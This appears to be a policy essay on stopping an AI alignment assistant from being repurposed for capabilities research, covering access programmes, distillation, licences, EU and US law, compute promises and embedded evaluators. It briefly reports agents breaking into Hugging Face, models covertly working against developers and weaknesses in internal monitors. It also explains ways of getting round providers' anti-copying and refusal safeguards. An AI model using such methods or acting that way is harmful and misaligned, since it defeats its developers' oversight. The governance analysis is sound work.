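A programme for alignment researchers would be more useful if it offered what providers withhold, such as fine-tuning of leading models, access to their internal signals, and versions from before safety training. Chen and colleagues' experiment, for example, needed an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that outsiders could not get. Researchers who test defences might also want a model that refuses less often, so that it could write jailbreaks or deceptive text.

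Daybreak's rules would suit such a programme poorly. Barring individuals from the highest tier would exclude independent researchers but still admit large companies, which have the most use for capabilities research. Banning resale would make little difference, because approved organisations would do the repurposing themselves. Vetting works best when honest and dishonest users are different people, such as a hospital's security team and a criminal gang, and is much less useful when the same researcher might work on alignment one week and capabilities the next.

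### Copying a model through its outputs

Users can copy some of a hosted model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, they collect answers from a strong "teacher" model and fine-tune a weaker "student" model to imitate them. Google Cloud offers this as an ordinary service for models such as Llama 3.1 (*Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*).

A student model can improve a lot by imitating a larger model's outputs, as Huan and colleagues' model did with solutions to mathematics problems. A student trained on records of an alignment assistant's work might gain some of its research skills, and the provider's filters would not apply to the student.

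Shevlane suggests limiting how many requests each user can make. Suppose the limit is 1 million tokens a day and someone needs 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 200 million tokens in total. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, the answers would cost $10,000, plus the cost of the prompts. One account would take 200 days to collect them, but 1,000 accounts would take less than five hours. Anthropic reports that distillation operations often use thousands of fake accounts, so a limit per user requires a reliable identity check.

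Anthropic also tries to make the outputs harder to exploit. Besides using classifiers to send suspected copying to a weaker model, it stops new accounts on its developer service from rewriting earlier parts of a Fable 5.1 conversation while keeping the record of Claude's thinking. Distillers had used that technique to extract the thinking. These measures can make copying harder, but the provider still has to give customers useful answers, and those answers can serve as training data.

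### Theft, open-weight models and staff

Someone who steals the weights doesn't have to pass any of the provider's checks. Shevlane recommends strong security against theft. The leak of Meta's first Llama model showed that vetting is not enough when users receive the weights themselves.

Even without a leak, other developers catch up. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best proprietary ones. If that gap holds, abilities that Anthropic and OpenAI restricted in September 2026 will be available in open-weight models between March and September 2027. Anyone could then fine-tune those models without an identity check or monitoring. Distillation could shorten the gap. An alignment assistant's more specialised skills might take longer to appear elsewhere if nobody else trained for them, but capabilities researchers need those skills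 least.

A delay of several months is clearly useful in cybersecurity, because repairs made in that time will still protect users when attackers have similar models. For example, OpenAI researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google fixed it.

The value of a delay is less clear for an alignment assistant. Six months of better research on detecting deception could have lasting value too. But if a company's capabilities researchers also had the assistant during that time, they could use it to build the next, more dangerous model sooner.

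Access controls do little to stop a developer from repurposing its own assistant. A company can keep records of fine-tuning, limit which employees may do it and require a second person's approval. These measures guard against a rogue employee, but not against a decision by management to use the assistant for capabilities research. Shevlane acknowledges that structured access could centralise power in developers' hands, and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access.

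### What restricted access costs independent researchers

Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o because they did not have the model's weights. New customers can no longer run such experiments on OpenAI's platform, and existing ones will lose the option in January 2027. Later researchers found the same effect in Llama-3.3-70B, so some of this work can continue on open-weight models. But results from an older model may not apply to the newest ones, which outsiders are least able to examine.

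Safeguards against misuse can also hinder legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many people who defend computer systems have found that leading models often refuse their requests. Alignment researchers who need jailbreaks or examples of deception are likely to have the same trouble, but with no programme like Daybreak to apply to.

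Interpretability research is even harder with a hosted model, because it requires access to internal signals. Shevlane proposes that a researcher send the provider an analysis tool, and that the provider run it on the model and return the results. The weights would stay private, but exploratory work would be slow because the researcher would have to decide what to measure before seeing anything. Alternatively, approved researchers could have deeper access if they agreed not to share details that would help someone copy the model.

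In either case, the company still chooses who may study its models, and it could turn away researchers likely to criticise it. Shevlane suggests that governments could require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access. He also proposes a shared platform that would host models from many developers, and whose expert staff would decide who may use which abilities. This would help academic laboratories that can't afford to run such a service themselves.

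Shevlane doubts that releasing everything openly would distribute power more evenly. Open release gives each person the freedom to use a system, but no say over what others do with it. He compares this to making handcuffs widely available, which would still mainly help the police, because they have the legal authority to use them. The comparison works for surveillance software, which employers can use on workers but workers can't use on employers. It is less convincing for safety research, because outsiders need the freedom to examine a model in order to check a company's claims.

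Closing fine-tuning to everyone is therefore a poor way to prevent capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can still use the leading general-purpose models as they are or fine-tune an open-weight model, while safety researchers lose a way to study how the newest models change under further training. Supervised fine-tuning on the provider's machines, open to vetted researchers including individuals, would let much of that work continue without releasing the weights. The provider would still have to accept that some of what these researchers learned could also help capabilities research.

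## Licences, laws and developers' commitments on use

Licences, laws and public promises can in principle restrict both outsiders who hold an assistant's weights and the company that built it, whereas access controls can restrict neither. But most of those in force concern harmful uses or very large models, and someone can use an alignment assistant for capabilities research without doing obvious harm or training a very large model.

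### Licences that follow the weights

A licence for an open-weight model can forbid certain uses and require anyone who passes on a modified copy to forbid the same uses. The licence for BLOOM, a language model that the BigScience research project released in 2022, works this way. It also counts a separate model trained to imitate BLOOM's outputs as a derivative, so its restrictions formally cover such models too. Google's terms for Gemma 2 and Meta's for Llama 3.2 also apply to fine-tuned copies.

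Many other models have no such limits. Chen and colleagues' agents trained small models from five families. Three of these families (Qwen3.5, Phi-4-mini and Olmo 3) have permissive licences, which let people use the models for any purpose and set their own terms for modified versions.

The licences that do restrict use mostly list harms, such as making weapons, writing malware or committing fraud. The Llama terms forbid fine-tuning an assistant to write malware, but not fine-tuning it to get better at mathematics. The Llama 2 licence did restrict one kind of capabilities research, by barring anyone from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. The clause seems to have been about competition, but it made no exception for safety, so it would also have stopped an alignment team from using Llama 2 to make a rival model more honest. Meta dropped the clause with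 Llama 3.1 in 2024 and instead asked developers to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

Companies that sell access to hosted models have similar clauses in their terms of service, and at least one has enforced them according to the purpose of the work. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms, which ban using Claude to build competing products, but that it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A provider can evidently allow one kind of work and refuse another, at least when the customer is a known rival and the model runs on the provider's own servers.

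Enforcement is much harder once the weights are public. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with links to the military, had built a tool for military intelligence on a Llama model. Meta's terms banned military use, and the company called the use unauthorised, but it had no way to take the weights back. After the first Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright notices that got some download links removed, but copies kept circulating. No court seems to have enforced a use restriction on an open-weight model. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights. If it doesn't, a licence is only a contract, and it may not bind someone who got the file from a third party and never agreed to the terms.

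Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models tend to pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm. When they wrote, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from a single site. They want better tools for tracing where a model came from. Such a tool might prove that a copy descends from a licensed assistant, but it wouldn't reveal what the copy's owner does with it. A licence reserving an assistant for alignment research would therefore mostly bind companies and universities that care about their legal position.

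### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, broadly the organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Providers must document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

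The Act does not specify when someone who fine-tunes another company's model takes on these duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an answer. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the indicative test for this is whether it took more than a third of the computing used to train the original:

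$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

A small example shows how far ordinary fine-tuning falls below this. For large language models of a common design, the European Commission (2025) approximates training compute as

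$$C \approx 6\,P\,D$$

where *P* is the number of parameters (weights) and *D* the number of training tokens. One of its own examples is a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 3.7 × 10²³ operations. A modifier's threshold for this model is a third of that, or 1.2 × 10²³.

O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens when they tried to restore filtered biology knowledge by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model on that many tokens takes 6 × 1.7 billion × 305 million, or 3.1 × 10¹⁸, operations. The table compares that with other modifications of the same model. The rows measured in processor time are based on a chip running at half its peak of 989 trillion operations a second, as in another of the Commission's examples.

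| Modification | Operations | Fraction of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour on one processor, like one of Chen and colleagues' experiments | 8.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1/140,000 |
| Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1/39,000 |
| 150 half-hour experiments added together | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1/920 |
| Fine-tuning on 12 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1 |

Even the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek R1 took only about 5% as many processor-hours as pretraining its base model. A different company doing that work would probably have used well under a third of the base model's training compute.

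The European Commission accepts that few modifications now meet its compute threshold, which it calls forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. But the amount of compute used is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk. Hossain and colleagues needed only 64 examples to make Llama-3-70B-Instruct answer harmful requests, and a user who repurposes an assistant with a new harness does no training at all.

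A modifier who passed the threshold would mainly have to document the modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier would have to notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties. Neither set of duties prohibits capabilities research. The Commission set the threshold partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that providers should consider smaller modifications, which would leave some responsibility with the company that released the assistant.

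The rules are stricter for a company that fine-tunes its own model. The Commission treats everything the company does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run as part of one lifecycle. If the original model has systemic risk, an alignment assistant made from it is legally the same model, and the company must keep assessing that risk. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service, the Commission suggests that who controls the weights may help determine who counts as the modifier.

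It is less clear whether the Act covers an assistant built on a model that never leaves the company. The guidelines count internal use as putting a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A developer could argue that research on its next model meets neither condition. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. That exemption might cover an assistant used only for alignment research. If so, using it for commercial development could bring it under the Act, making this one of the few cases where repurposing itself might change what the law requires.

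Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### State laws and federal guidance in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, but a person becomes a "frontier developer" only by using, or planning to use, that much computing themselves. Fine-tuning another developer's model with less computing than that does not bring a laboratory under the law, however capable the resulting model is.

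The law does cover a developer's internal use. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The possible causes it lists are a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A company that moved its alignment agents to capabilities research would have something to report only if it thought the move raised one of those risks.

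New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, including the 10²⁶ threshold and the focus on the largest companies, so it probably also leaves out small modifiers.

Illinois goes further on verification. SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The revenue threshold excludes nearly everyone who fine-tunes another company's model. For the companies it does cover, auditors can only check compliance with existing duties, and the California law that other states have been following doesn't require developers to keep alignment assistants for alignment work.

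The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025. NIST advises developers to predict before training how people might misuse a model, to protect the weights in proportion to that risk, and to consider before release that people might fine-tune safeguards away. This advice applies to an alignment assistant that someone might retrain for hacking or work on pathogens. Capabilities research isn't misuse in NIST's sense, because the guidance concerns deliberate harm to public safety and similar abuses.

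### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the new team, whose first goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The promise is the clearest example of a developer reserving a resource for alignment.

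Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never come close to getting the promised 20% of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. Leike resigned that month. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team soon after he and Sutskever left.

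Outsiders could not check OpenAI's promise because the company did not publish how much computing it had secured or how it would spread the 20% over four years. The wording also let the team's share of OpenAI's total computing shrink as that total grew. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its 2023 processors for the whole period and its total had doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen from 20% to 2.5% after three years without OpenAI breaking its promise. Promising a share of current computing, and publishing the total, would have avoided both problems.

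### Thresholds for automated AI research

The leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out abilities that would oblige them to take extra precautions. Those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all included the ability to automate AI research. The versions in force in spring 2025 set these thresholds:

| Developer | One threshold | Another threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As much help as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automated AI research, shown for example by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
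| Anthropic | Fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Dramatically speeding up the growth of AI capabilities |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially speeding up AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | Fully automating any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost |

The thresholds concern what a model can do or has done, so a capable enough alignment assistant would cross them even if people had used it only for alignment. Crossing one mostly obliges the company to guard the weights better or make a stronger case that the model is safe. OpenAI promised to halt further development at its highest level until it had suitable safeguards. None of the frameworks reserved such a model for safety research or limited how much of its work could go to capabilities research.

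Developers' commitments also depend on their own assessments of their models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought this was weak evidence because of the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. It also thought Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. If so, an assistant might do a great deal of capabilities research while its developer still considered it below the threshold.

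### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An outsider with an employee's access could see what a developer's agents work on, which no licence or published framework reveals. Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, signed a White House document that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The commitment is voluntary, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between evaluators and companies, with no uniform rules and possible conflicts of interest.

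These pledges built on the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk of misalignment in agents used inside the companies.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic was to fund the evaluation directly. It also notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

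In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers much closer access, including company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic can't block what they publish, but it can ask them to remove details in a few categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may then tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that METR's researchers don't get that restricted information at all. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies have given it access and free use of their models.

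OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Evaluator | Task | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase; a second assessment not yet settled |
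| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying the models' internal signals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI promising access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Critics compared this with what Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has a say in who is on many of the teams and which staff they meet. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four projects but considers the access far short of an employee's because, for example, the evaluators can't read internal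 Slack messages. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI also saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

Zvi observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator who studies one training run may learn a lot about deception in that model but nothing about how the company divides its agents between alignment and capabilities work. METR's broader role at Anthropic covers the company's practices, so METR could in principle notice how Anthropic divides its agents. But Anthropic has made no promise about that division that METR could check.

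### Proposals to divide AI labour

Developers could fill this gap by reserving for safety part of the work their AI agents do and part of the computing those agents use. In 2024, a group of researchers that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The same idea could apply to agents as they take over more of the research. Such a rule would still let a company use the assistant for capabilities research, but it is meant to give alignment a definite share of the benefit.

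The share would have to include computing for experiments as well as the agents' own time. An alignment team with a thousand agents but no processors for training models could write many plans and test few of them. Leike's complaint at OpenAI was about a shortage of computing, not of people.

A milder proposal is to have companies report how they divide the work, without requiring a particular split. Anthropic already estimates what fraction of its AI research Claude leads, so sorting the same tasks by purpose might not take much more effort. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research have also proposed that developers adopt internal usage policies, which would set out who may use an advanced system inside the company and for what. An embedded evaluator could then check the company's records against the written policy.

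Verification is the most obvious difficulty. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists classifying computing workloads and verifying claims about them as unsolved technical problems. Alignment research would be especially hard to distinguish from capabilities research by processor activity alone.

An embedded evaluator could read the agents' instructions and logs instead. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a leading AI company because they would spend most of their time trying to keep up with the documents. This is a passing comment to a trade magazine, but METR's experience supports it. Two of its staff and another researcher investigated a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a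 site for sharing AI models. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

Estimating how a company divides its AI labour is much easier than finding every dangerous incident, because a sample is enough. If an evaluator drew 400 tasks at random, giving tasks that used more computing a proportionally higher chance of selection, the estimated share of labour spent on safety would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. At 15 minutes per task, the review would take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks for one person. This only works if the logs are complete and the evaluator, not the company, draws the sample. METR's *Updates* gives some reason to doubt that the logs would be complete, since it reports that testers found new weaknesses in the systems that both Anthropic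 and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents.

A larger sample wouldn't settle what counts as safety research. If reviewers couldn't agree on 80 of the 400 tasks, the company could change its reported safety share by up to 20 percentage points through its labelling, and it would have a strong incentive to count the disputed tasks as safety research. Ren and colleagues found that one popular alignment test largely tracked general ability, which shows how easily a company could fill a safety quota with work that improves its products. Reporting disputed tasks as a third category would partly address this, because readers could see how many there were.

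Competition is the other main objection. If a company moves 20% of its capabilities labour to safety and progress is proportional to labour, work that would have taken 12 months takes 15. If progress rises only with the square root of labour, it takes about 13.4. A company a year ahead of its rivals would still be ahead after either delay, but one a few weeks ahead would probably lose its lead, and its managers would face pressure to cut the reserve just when the models were becoming most dangerous. OpenAI's experience with its 20% promise suggests that a voluntary reserve may not last even until then.

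Supporters can reply that a rule for every large developer would remove most of this disadvantage, at least within one country. It would also avoid the risk that companies break competition law by agreeing to slow down. Reporting alone slows a developer very little. Companies could keep their figures from rivals by giving them confidentially to a regulator, and California already has a channel for this in the summaries of internal risk that SB 53 requires. A foreign competitor could still put all its AI labour into capabilities, so a compulsory reserve is harder to defend than a duty to report. Reporting would let people outside the company find out how much of an alignment assistant's work still went to alignment, but it would not stop anyone from repurposing the assistant.
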